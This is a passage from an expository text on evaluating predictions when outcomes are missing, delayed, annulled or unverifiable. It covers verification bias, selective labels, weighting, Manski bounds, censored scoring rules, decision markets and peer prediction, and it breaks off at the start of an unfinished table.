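The correction also works poorly when the checked group contains few sick people who tested negative, as the simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* show. In the example, the corrected sensitivity depends on just two such people. About 12% of the time, a random tenth would contain none of the 20 sick people who tested negative, and the corrected sensitivity would be 100%. If it contained four, the corrected sensitivity would be 67%.

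Many researchers have overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976–1980, and another that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

Filling the gap with a weaker check causes a different error. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the gold-standard X-ray. Researchers counted the other 74 as clot-free if no evidence of a clot appeared later. Using a weaker standard for negatives can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Labelling code "clean" because nobody has found a defect within 90 days carries the same risk.

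### When a past decision hides the outcome

A court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases him beforehand. If the judge keeps him in jail, more checking can't reveal whether he would have come back, because he never had the chance. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

Missing outcomes make it hard to compare human decisions with an algorithm's. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lender that wanted to automate its loan decisions. If the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the repayment record shows who was right, but there is no such record if the algorithm would have approved a loan that the officer refused. The officer may also have noticed something that isn't on file, so refused applicants could be worse risks than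 approved ones who look the same on paper. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) raises the same concern about judges.

Contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases roughly at random, and that out of every 100 defendants a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict one releases 70. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 that an algorithm rates as riskiest. They know what the remaining 70 did after release, so they can compare them with the strict judge's 70. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), this method showed that algorithms can outperform some judges. The method can't test an algorithm that would release any of the ten defendants the lenient judge jailed.

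Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a randomised trial instead. In 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. The judge saw a recommendation from a risk-scoring formula in about half of the cases, picked at random. Because the selection was random, both halves should contain the same share of people who would behave if released without a deposit. The court can observe those who are released and behave, but it can't identify those who are given cash bail unnecessarily. If the recommendation lowers the share who are released and behave by three percentage points, it must therefore raise the share given unnecessary cash bail by three points. This let the researchers measure the change in the judge's error rate, and they found no significant improvement.

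The trial could only set bounds on how well the formula would do by itself. In 9.4% of the cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the judge set cash bail although the formula favoured release. In each of these, either the judge or the formula was wrong. Those cases alone leave a range about 19 percentage points wide for the difference between their error rates. Using both halves of the trial narrows the range, and for predicting violent crime it was narrow enough to show that the formula made more errors than the judge. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but that result is from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

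### When delay alone causes the bias

Delay can distort a record even if every answer eventually arrives. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether some event will happen within ten years, and that the event happens for 300 of them, at a steady 30 a year. A question can resolve yes at any time in those ten years, but it can resolve no only once they are over.

| Time since the questions opened | Yes | No | Yes as a share of resolved |
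|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 years | 270 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 years | 300 | 700 | 30% |

One forecaster gave every event a 30% chance, and another gave every event 90%. After three years, the only questions that have resolved are about events that happened, so the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.49 and the second has 0.01, which looks far better. Once all the questions have resolved, only 30% of the events will have happened, and the scores will be 0.21 and 0.57.

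Adding new questions every year doesn't remove the bias. If a platform opens 1,000 such questions at the start of each year, after 12 years 4,350 have resolved, 52% of them yes. The remedy is to keep only questions whose deadline has passed, including those that resolved early. That leaves 3,000 questions, 30% of which resolved yes.

In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated a forecaster who knew the true probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann also examined 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines after the data were collected, but including them raised the share of yes answers for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record.

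Waiting for deadlines can take decades. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, where the chance of one above 6.7 was under 10%. Counting only the earthquakes that have happened makes the forecasts look too low, because forecasts for the other areas can't resolve to "no" until 2038. Lehmann's preferred solution is to ask for a probability for each year. A forecaster who gave each of the 1,000 events a 3% chance per year would have expected 90 yeses after three years, which is how many there were.

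The direction of the bias depends on the question's wording. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which could resolve early only as no. An AI model that knows the date of the test can answer such a question without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set and 10% in another had this flaw.

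Early resolutions can also make progress look faster than expected. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looks at 41 questions about when AI milestones would arrive. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. It therefore also checks how many of the 41 questions forecasters had expected to resolve by then. Forecasters had given four questions a 25–50% chance of resolving by then, and one of those four had, which is about what the forecasts implied.

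### Weighting the resolved cases

If outcomes are missing at random, analysts can correct the average by giving more weight to the kinds of case that rarely resolve. For example, if a company has 1,000 claims, half easy and half hard, each group should get half the weight in the average, even if most of the resolved claims are easy.

| | Claims | Resolved | Correct among resolved | Weight of each | Estimated correct |
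|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 150 (30%) | 120 (80%) | 1/0.3 = 3.33 | 400 |
| Hard | 500 | 50 (10%) | 20 (40%) | 1/0.1 = 10 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 140 (70%) | | 600 |

The raw 70% is too high because three-quarters of the resolved claims are easy. Inverse-probability weighting counts each resolved claim 1/p times, where p is the probability that a claim of its kind resolves. This lowers the estimated accuracy to 60%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) traces the method to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

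The method needs every kind of claim to have a reasonable chance of resolving. If only two of the 500 hard claims had resolved, each would stand for 250. The overall estimate would be 40% if neither was correct, 65% if one was, and 90% if both were. If no hard claim ever resolved, there would be nothing to weight. This happens often with selective labels, because some kinds of applicants never get a loan from anyone. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that standard corrections can therefore fail even if the decision-makers used no unrecorded information. They suggest that where experts consistently agree, their verdict can be used as the missing answer. That is reasonable if the experts are reliable, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make.

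Weighting also assumes that correct and incorrect claims of the same difficulty are equally likely to resolve. This is often false. For example, confirmation comes sooner for cancer drugs that extend life.

Statisticians disagree about whether recording more features solves this problem. Donald Rubin, who popularised the term "missing at random" in 1976, argued that the assumption becomes more plausible as researchers record more about each case. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reply that there is no general reason to expect this. A simple example supports them. Suppose half of all claims are correct, a coin toss decides which ones get checked, and a claim makes the news if it is correct or if someone checks it. The checked claims are a fair sample of all claims. But among claims in the news, half of the checked ones are correct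 and all of the unchecked ones are, so an analyst who adjusted for news coverage would introduce a bias.

### Bounds that assume nothing

In 1989 the economist Charles Manski asked what the data show if analysts assume nothing about the missing outcomes. Of the company's 1,000 claims, 140 are known to be correct and 800 are unresolved. If all 800 are wrong, overall accuracy is 14%. If all 800 are right, it is 94%. In general, if a share r has resolved and a share a of those is correct,

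ra ≤ overall accuracy ≤ ra + (1 − r).

The width of the interval is 1 − r, the unresolved share. If only 20% of claims resolve, the interval is 80 percentage points wide, even with a million claims. Dominitz and Manski apply the formula to a US election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

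Bounds this wide are seldom useful by themselves, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends starting with them because they are so hard to dispute. Analysts can then add assumptions one at a time and see how each one changes the bounds. The results for the company's claims are as follows.

| Assumed accuracy of unresolved claims, compared with resolved claims of the same difficulty | Overall accuracy |
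|---|---|
| Anything | 14–94% |
| No higher | 14–60% |
| Within 20 points | 44–76% |
| Within 10 points | 52–68% |
| The same | 60% |

Stronger assumptions give narrower answers that people have less reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." The choice of 20 or 10 points therefore needs evidence. For polls, Dominitz and Manski suggest following up people who didn't respond and comparing polls with election results. For claims, a random audit of the unresolved ones would provide the same kind of evidence.

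The table is a simple sensitivity analysis, which shows how a conclusion changes when an assumption changes. Another version varies how strongly a case's chance of being resolved depends on its answer.

| Chance that a correct claim resolves, relative to an incorrect one of the same difficulty | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-third | 79% |
| Half | 73% |
| Equal | 60% |
| Double | 46% |
| Triple | 38% |

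This version is useful when a decision depends on a threshold. The estimate falls below 50% if correct claims are more than about 1.6 times as likely to resolve as incorrect ones. A manager who wants to know whether the analysts are right more often than wrong can ask whether a ratio that high is plausible, which it isn't if errors are usually discovered first.

### Missing outcomes in AI evaluation

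Users rate only a small share of AI chatbot conversations, and most ratings come from users with strong feelings. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a system with 34% positive ratings and an estimated true quality of 83%. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users were more than nine times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested a correction for selective ratings on answers that GPT-4 had scored. They treated GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulated users who rated only some of the answers, selectively. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the corrected estimate by 4 to 13. But the correction worked only when they supplied rough figures for how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without these figures, similar models were off by 22 to 33 points,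 because the same ratings could come from a bad system or from a good one whose satisfied users stay silent. They say companies can get these figures from their feedback, which seems optimistic because counts of positive and negative ratings depend on the system's quality as well as on users' willingness to respond.

Chen and colleagues use a language model to supply some of the missing information. Companies often keep transcripts of customer-service chats that nobody rated, and a model can classify each one by whether it solved the customer's problem. Suppose that, among rated chats, the model labels as solved 90% of those with satisfied customers and 20% of those with dissatisfied ones. If the same rates hold for unrated chats and the model labels 62% of them as solved, then 60% of those customers were satisfied, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With five possible ratings instead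 of two, many different mixes of ratings could produce the same percentage, so the result is a range. In tests that combined real chats with simulated missing ratings, these ranges were about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds.

The model can be inaccurate, as long as its errors are as common among customers who leave a rating as among equally satisfied customers who don't. This would fail if, for example, customers in a hurry skipped the rating and also wrote short messages that the model misread.

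When researchers choose which outputs people will review, they know each output's probability of being reviewed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* describes a design in which a language model rates every output and people rate some of them. The estimate is the model's average rating plus the weighted average gap between human and model ratings. If raters can drop out, researchers have to estimate the probability that each rater finishes, as in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

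Published benchmark scores are also selective, because researchers choose which datasets to report. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tries to correct for this by modeling both the scores and the decision to report them. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimated correlation between the two hit its mathematical limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. Other estimates had opposite signs, with 0.87 for one pair of image datasets and −0.90 for machine translation. A reliable correction would need something that affects which scores researchers report but not the scores themselves, such as a journal's page limit.

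Companies can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. If eight versions are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.4 standard errors too high on average. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) replayed this kind of selection on families of three to eight models. The effect was small, and a wider margin of error accounted for it.

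Wide bounds can still be enough for a decision. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study audits of algorithms that decide matters such as bail or credit, where regulators may ask whether a fairer or more accurate alternative exists. They show that an auditor can sometimes construct an algorithm that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair than the one being audited, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

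## How can predictions be scored when outcomes come late or only for some?

Weighting helps an analyst judge answers already given. Scoring is harder, because forecasters who know the rules can change their answers to get a better score. If only some questions end up counting, even a proper scoring rule can reward a probability that the forecaster doesn't believe.

### When annulled questions distort the score

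Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. The question about it resolves 90% of the time if the event happens but only 45% of the time if it doesn't, perhaps because newspapers report the event but often nobody can confirm that it didn't take place. Otherwise the platform annuls the question. On average, 1,000 such questions would end like this:

| | Resolved | Annulled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
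| Event happens | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Event doesn't happen | 315 | 385 | 700 |
| All | 585 | 415 | 1,000 |

The event happened in 46% of the resolved questions, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 46%. A forecaster who gives the true probability of 30% gets an average Brier score of 0.275 on the resolved questions, while one who says 46% gets a better score of 0.249. An exchange that refunds annulled contracts creates the same incentive, because a buyer breaks even at 46 cents instead of 30.

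In general, if the true probability is p, and the question resolves with probability a when the event happens and b when it doesn't, the best report is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Annulment multiplies the honest odds by a/b, which here turns 3 to 7 into 6 to 7. If a and b are equal, the best report is p, and dropping annulled questions is harmless even if the platform annuls most questions. For example, a government shutdown that stops the release of unemployment figures probably has little to do with what the figures would have been. But a company that stops publishing its accounts is often in trouble. If a platform annuls questions about such companies' profits, it mostly removes cases where the answer would have been no, and the score rewards forecasts that are too high.

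The platform can ask for the probability that the event happens *given that the question resolves*, in which case an honest forecaster would answer 46%. It can also weight each yes by 1/0.9 and each no by 1/0.45, which restores the original 300 yeses and 700 noes. But the weighting requires knowing a and b, and usually the only way to learn them is to investigate the annulled questions.

### Random audits

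An organisation that can't check every answer can draw lots. It checks each answer with a known probability q, multiplies the score of each checked answer by 1/q, and gives every unchecked answer a zero. If s is the expected score of a report when a check is certain, its expected score under the lottery is

q × (s/q) + (1 − q) × 0 = s.

This holds for every possible report, so the report that was best before is still best. The proof requires that q is above zero and that the lottery does not depend on whether the answer is right.

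If every answer has the same chance q of being checked, forecasters do best by being honest even without the multiplier. In that case, the multiplier only keeps the stakes as high as they would be if every answer were checked. It matters more when some answers are more likely to be checked than others, because forecasters would otherwise concentrate their effort on the answers most likely to be checked.

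Random audits add noise to the scores. The variance of a weighted score is E[s²]/q − (E[s])², where s is now the score a forecaster would get if a check were certain, so the first term grows in proportion to 1/q. The table shows a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.7 to events that have a 0.7 chance, so her expected Brier score is 0.21. The last two columns show how many answers and checks are needed to estimate her average score with a standard error of 0.02.

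| Chance of a check | Standard deviation of one score | Answers needed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.18 | 84 | 84 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1,832 | 183 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 3,775 | 189 |
| 1% | 2.78 | 19,315 | 193 |

The number of checks needed roughly doubles at first and then barely rises. Most of the extra noise comes from chance variation in how many answers get checked. If q is the same for all answers, an auditor who only wants to measure accuracy can average over the checked answers, and 84 checks are enough at any q.

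Noise is a bigger problem when scores determine pay. If a forecast has a 1% chance of being checked, a payment of $1 becomes a 1% chance of $100. The proof assumes that forecasters care only about the average payment, but someone who dislikes risk may move her forecasts towards 50% to avoid a terrible score. A contest that rewards only the top few creates the opposite incentive, because an extreme forecast gives a better chance of coming first.

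### Decision markets

An organisation might prefer to check the claims that forecasters doubt most, but this gives forecasters a reason to influence which claims it checks. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, illustrate the problem with a manager hiring one of two software developers. One prediction market estimates developer A's chance of finishing a project on time if hired, and another estimates developer B's. The manager hires whoever has the higher estimate and cancels the other market. Each forecaster's pay depends on how much she improves on the previous forecast.

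The markets stand at 60% for A and 80% for B, and an expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. If she is honest, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she pushes B's estimate down to 65%, the manager hires A, and she gets paid for correcting A's estimate without losing any money on her false forecast about B.

A decision market removes this incentive by leaving the choice partly to chance. The forecasts can affect each option's probability of being chosen, but every option must have some chance, and the organiser divides the scores for the chosen option by its probability. Suppose the manager hires the favourite 95% of the time. Under the Brier score, correcting A's estimate improves the forecaster's expected score by 0.01 whether or not A is the favourite, because a 5% chance of the score divided by 0.05 has the same expected value as a 95% chance of the score divided by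 0.95. Misstating B's chance worsens her expected score by 0.0225, whether or not B is the favourite. She can therefore expect to gain 0.01 if she is honest and to lose 0.0125 if she lies.

Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can work if some option has no chance of being chosen, because an expert's pay would never depend on what she said about that option. As an option's chance approaches zero, the multiplier grows, and so does the maximum the organiser might have to pay. The organiser must also sometimes choose an option that looks worse. This is a serious problem in hiring but a small one in auditing, where checking a claim that looked sound only takes up a checker's time. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this inefficiency. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adapts the method to markets in which people trade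 contracts.

### Replication Markets

*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to use decision markets in SCORE, the large replication programme. SCORE needed forecasts for about 3,000 papers but expected only about 250 replications, so traders might guess which claims would be tested and ignore the rest. The simplest design in the paper gives every claim a 5% chance of being tested and pays traders 20 times the normal payoff if it is. A more ambitious version would give doubtful claims a higher chance of being tested.

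SCORE's organisers chose claims for testing by stratified random sampling, so the forecasts did not influence the selection. Trading was thin in the first round, when 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or about six per claim.

The true chance of a replication was also hard to know in advance, and it was much higher in SCORE's first phase than in its second. If the estimated chance is q and the true chance is q′, the expected score is q′/q times what it should be, but the honest report is still the best one. The incentive fails only if the chance depends on the result, for example if teams are more likely to finish a replication that is going well, or if traders can influence the chance.

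### A small trial of random checks

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, posted in December 2019, describes a trial with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of industrial development in Western Europe. Nineteen forecasters predicted how accurate she would judge each claim to be after about 45 minutes of research. The organisers then chose eight of the ten at random, and she spent six hours researching them.

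The forecasters did not know which claims she would research, so they had a reason to work on all ten. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* points out that this would also hold for many more claims, as long as the expected rewards stayed about the same.

The forecasters' combined predictions averaged a logarithmic score of −0.5, roughly what someone gets for giving a 70% chance to an event that happens. Van Nostrand's own first estimates, which took her three minutes each, scored about −4, equivalent to giving the event about a 5% chance. A second group, recruited from an online platform for small paid tasks, did no better than her first estimates. But the first group's forecasts cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, and the organisers estimated that they gave only about 73% as much value for the same money.

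The trial provides little evidence about rare checks, because each claim had an 80% chance of being chosen. The forecasters were predicting one person's judgment, and she read their sources, but not their opinions, before making it. Two smaller, earlier trials produced poor predictions. A commenter on the first post also questions whether the payments would work on an open platform. If organisers can't take money away for bad forecasts, people may earn something just by signing up and answering at random.

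### Predictions of when something will happen

Some forecasts give the probability that an event will happen by a certain time, and some cases drop out of view before then. Graf and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*, introduced a Brier score that allows for this. Let r be the forecast probability that the event happens by time τ, and let G(t) be the probability that a case is still under observation after time t. Each case then contributes one of three amounts:

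- (1 − r)²/G(T) if the event happened at time T, by τ, while the case was under observation.
- r²/G(τ) if the case was still under observation at τ and the event hadn't happened.
- 0 if the case dropped out before τ and before the event.

The score is the average over all cases, including those that contribute 0. Analysts usually estimate G with the Kaplan–Meier method, treating departures as the events.

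The earlier example of 100 tasks shows how the weights work. Suppose forecasters predicted whether each task would resolve within three years. Ten tasks left observation after the first year and 16 after the second.

| | Tasks | G | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved in year 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Resolved in year 2 | 14 | 0.875 | 1.14 | 16 |
| Resolved in year 3 | 4 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
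| Still open after 3 years | 36 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 57.6 |
| Left before resolving | 26 | – | 0 | 0 |

The weighted counts add up to 100, and 42.4 of that total resolved, which matches the Kaplan–Meier estimate. A forecaster who gives every task the same probability therefore gets the best score by saying 42.4%. If the analyst had dropped the 26 tasks that left, the best-scoring probability would have been 51%.

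The weights work because an event at time u is recorded with probability G(u) and then given weight 1/G(u), so on average it counts once. This requires that departures are unrelated to when the event would have happened, that G is correct for each case, and that G(τ) is above zero. If G is very small, a few cases can dominate the score. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) caps the weights, for example at 100, which reduces the noise but adds some bias.

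Kvamme and Borgan also show how the score can fail when observation ends on a fixed date. They compared two models that predicted when customers would leave a music-streaming service, using records up to 29 January 2017. One model allowed for customers who had not left yet. The other ignored customers once their records ended, so it overestimated how many would leave. For longer periods, the second model got better weighted scores, although Kvamme and Borgan believe its predictions were worse.

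This happens because a customer's joining date determines how long she can be observed. A customer who joined a year before the records end can count as having left within two years, but not as having stayed for two. If G doesn't depend on joining dates, the weights are wrong for her. If it does, G is zero for her at two years, and no weight can make up for the missing cases. Kvamme and Borgan propose scoring two-year predictions only for customers who joined at least two years before the records end, whether or not they left. This is the same as scoring only the questions whose deadlines have passed.

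### Which survival scores are proper?

In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested popular scores on simulated data, where they knew the true probabilities. For three of these, they constructed a false forecast that scored better than the true one.

| Score | Better if | True forecast | False forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
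| Weighted Brier score | lower | 0.220 | 0.204 |
| Survival-CRPS | lower | 3.884 | 1.646 |
| Concordance | higher | 0.541 | 0.749 |

The weighted Brier score failed because some kinds of cases were more likely to drop out than others, and G did not account for this. The survival-CRPS adds up squared errors over time without weights. If observation always ends after two years, a forecaster gets the best survival-CRPS by predicting that the event is certain to happen by then. Concordance measures only whether a forecast puts cases in the right order, so a forecast can score well even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

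Rindt and colleagues prove that a version of the logarithmic score is proper. If the event is observed, the score is the logarithm of the forecast probability density at that moment. If the case drops out first, the score is the logarithm of the forecast probability that the event would happen after the dropout time. For example, a forecaster who gave a task an 80% chance of staying open for more than a year gets log 0.8, or −0.22, if the task drops out after exactly a year. This score doesn't require estimating G. Dropping out still mustn't depend on when the event would have happened, except through information that the forecast takes into account.

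Other scores can also be proper if their weights are right. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, extended four standard rules to censored data and proved them proper under certain conditions. The source of the weights matters. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, compared the true forecast with four others in each of four simulated settings. When they calculated the weights from the forecast being tested, some scores ranked the true forecast last. Their own scores, whose weights don't depend on the forecast, ranked it first in all four settings.

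Because the weighted Brier score counts cases that are still open when observation stops, Kvamme and Borgan's derivation requires only that G(τ) be above zero. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that the score also becomes improper when observation stops before every case has had the event, which would rule it out for any kind of task that sometimes never resolves. But their formula leaves out the cases that are still open. Applied to the 100 tasks, it would drop the 36 open ones and make 100% the best forecast.

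It is still safer not to score forecasts for the very end of the record, when an analyst may mistake open cases for departures. Zobolas and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 test cases. If the score is averaged over time, they suggest ending the average at about the 80th percentile of follow-up.

When a question may be either answered or annulled, a forecaster can predict which will happen first and when. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026) uses a weighted Brier score for such predictions. The score is proper if cases drop out of observation independently of their features and the analyst correctly estimates G, the probability that a case has not dropped out by a given time.

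### Ambiguous outcomes

Sometimes the evidence arrives on time but doesn't clearly support either answer. The platform can then annul the question, force a yes or no, or score forecasts against a value in between. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a clear yes, a 50% chance of a clear no and a 20% chance of an unclear outcome. The best probability for her to report depends on which rule the platform uses for unclear outcomes.

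| Rule for unclear outcomes | Best report |
|---|---|
| Annul the question | 37.5% |
| Count as no | 30% |
| Count as yes | 50% |
| A judge decides, and says yes a quarter of the time | 35% |
| Score against 0.5 | 40% |

If a judge decides the outcome, forecasters have to predict the judge's decision as well as the event. With a graded value g, the Brier score for a report r becomes (r − g)², and the best report is the average value of g that the forecaster expects. Here that is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 40%. If the judge tossed a coin instead of giving a grade of 0.5, the best report would still be 40%, but the scores would depend partly on luck.

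When Kalshi settles an unclear contract at the last traded price, a trader who bought near that price in effect gets a refund, so the fair price in the example is 37.5 cents, the same as with annulment. Kalshi and Polymarket can treat the same unclear outcome differently, as they did with Cardi B's halftime appearance, so traders with the same beliefs can reasonably pay different prices on the two exchanges.

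Counting unclear outcomes as "no" works well for questions about whether something has been clearly documented. Graded values are better for questions of degree, such as how accurate a historical claim is. Van Nostrand settled each claim in her trial with a probability distribution instead of a verdict. Someone still has to choose the grade, and people can dispute it just as they can a yes or no. Forecasters can give a meaningful probability under any of these rules if they know beforehand which one applies.

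### The cost of waiting

A contract that costs 97 cents and pays $1 in five years returns 0.6% a year, even if the event is certain. Few people will tie up money for that return, so a price that is slightly too low can stay that way.

The effect is large at ordinary interest rates. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, $1 in five years is worth 82 cents today. For an event with a 97% chance, a "yes" contract is then worth 80 cents and a "no" contract 2.5 cents. The two contracts together cost $1, so buying "no" makes sense only when "yes" costs more than 97.5 cents. At any price between 80 and 97.5 cents, nobody gains by buying either contract and holding it to the end. For an event with a 3% chance, the range is 2.5 to 20 cents, so a price of 20 cents may not mean that traders think the chance is 20%.

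| Years until payment | Width of the range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cents |
| 5 | 18 cents |
| 10 | 32 cents |
| 20 | 54 cents |

Traders can profit before a contract ends by selling it once the price has moved in their favor, but only if other traders correct the price soon enough.

An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on money tied up in open contracts. Paying the full 4% eliminates the range, and paying 3% shrinks the five-year range to about 5 cents. Interest at the ordinary rate does not compensate traders for the risk that the exchange closes or cancels the question before it pays out.

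Interim scoring can also shorten the wait. If a platform asks for a probability for each year, as Lehmann recommends, it can score each one when that year ends. This uses real outcomes, but it tests only the years that have passed. Suppose two forecasters both give an event a 10% chance in each of the first two years, if it hasn't already happened. For each later year, one gives 10% and the other 1%. Their five-year probabilities are 41% and 21%, but their scores after two years are identical. Jonkers and colleagues point out that no score can distinguish forecasts that differ only after the observation period.

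A platform could instead score today's forecast against next year's consensus. This rewards honesty if the consensus will be right on average. But a forecaster who believes the chance is 30%, and expects everyone else to keep saying 60%, will score best by saying 60%.

Delay can also make participants lose interest. Liu and colleagues worried about this because they expected replication results to take about a year, so they awarded monthly prizes based on a method that doesn't use outcomes.

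## How can predictions be scored when no outcome will arrive?

Nobody will ever observe how many people would have died in a pandemic under a policy the government never adopted. Most research claims will never be retested either. To reward good forecasts on such questions, an organiser has to compare each forecast with other people's forecasts or with the same forecaster's answers to related questions.

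### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose two readers separately judge whether a published paper has a serious flaw, and each earns $10 if their verdicts match. Of every 100 papers, 20 are flawed. Each reader notices the flaw in 12 of the 20 and wrongly sees a flaw in 4 of the 80 sound papers.

A reader who notices a flaw can be 75% sure it is real, because 12 of the 16 flaws she sees are. But real flaws are easy to miss, so there is only a 46% chance that the other reader has seen one too. If she is paid for agreeing with the other reader, she expects to earn more by calling the paper sound. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) points out that paying for agreement brings out only what people know in common, not what they believe.

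### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a fix called peer prediction. The organiser treats each reader's verdict as a forecast of the other reader's verdict and grades it with a proper scoring rule. A reader who notices a flaw should expect the other to report one with probability 46%, and a reader who notices nothing should expect it with probability 10%. So the organiser enters a forecast of 46% for her if she reports a flaw and 10% if she calls the paper sound. When she has seen a flaw, her expected Brier score is 0.25 if she reports it and 0.38 if she calls the paper sound. Lower is better, so honesty gives her the better expected score, provided the other reader is honest too.

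The organiser has to know all these percentages in advance. Readers can also do better by calling every paper sound without opening it, scoring an average of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for honest work. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) cites experiments in which people settled on dishonest patterns like this more often than on the honest one.

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. An answer earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In the example, 60% of readers notice the flaw in a flawed paper, but their average prediction is only about 32%, because those who missed it expect few others to see one. For a sound paper, 5% report a flaw and the average prediction is 12%. "Flawed" is therefore more common than predicted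 only when the paper is flawed, so a reader who has seen a flaw can expect a bonus for reporting it even if she thinks she is in the minority. The organiser doesn't need to know these percentages beforehand, but the group must be large and everyone must start from the same background beliefs.

Both methods reward honest answers when their assumptions hold, but their scores don't measure accuracy. A high score may only mean that a person's answers are statistically related to other people's.

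### Surrogate scoring rules

Liu and Chen wanted a score that equals, on average, the one a forecaster would get if the truth were known. Suppose the organiser has a noisy signal s of the truth, with two known error rates:

- e₀ is the probability that s = 1 when the truth is 0.
- e₁ is the probability that s = 0 when the truth is 1.

Let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the ordinary scores for a forecast p when the truth is 1 or 0. The organiser needs a score A to give when s = 1 and a score B to give when s = 0, such that the average is right whatever the truth is:

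(1 − e₁)A + e₁B = S(p, 1)

e₀A + (1 − e₀)B = S(p, 0)

Solving the two equations gives the surrogate scoring rule:

A = [(1 − e₀)S(p, 1) − e₁S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

B = [(1 − e₁)S(p, 0) − e₀S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

For example, suppose e₀ = 0.1, e₁ = 0.2 and the forecast is 0.7, which has a Brier score of 0.09 if the truth is 1 and 0.49 if it is 0. The surrogate scores are A = −0.024 when the signal is 1 and B = 0.547 when it is 0. The forecaster gets A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time if the truth is 1, which averages 0.09, and A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time if the truth is 0, which averages 0.49. Because these averages match the ordinary scores, her best report is still her true belief. If the organiser had treated the signal as the truth, a forecaster who believed 70% would have done best by reporting 59%.

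The correction makes scores noisier because it divides the gap between the two possible scores by 1 − e₀ − e₁. The table shows this for a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.7 to events that have a 0.7 chance of happening. The last column lists the number of answers needed to estimate her average score with a standard error of 0.02.

| Signal | Score if s = 1 | Score if s = 0 | Answers needed |
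|---|---|---|---|
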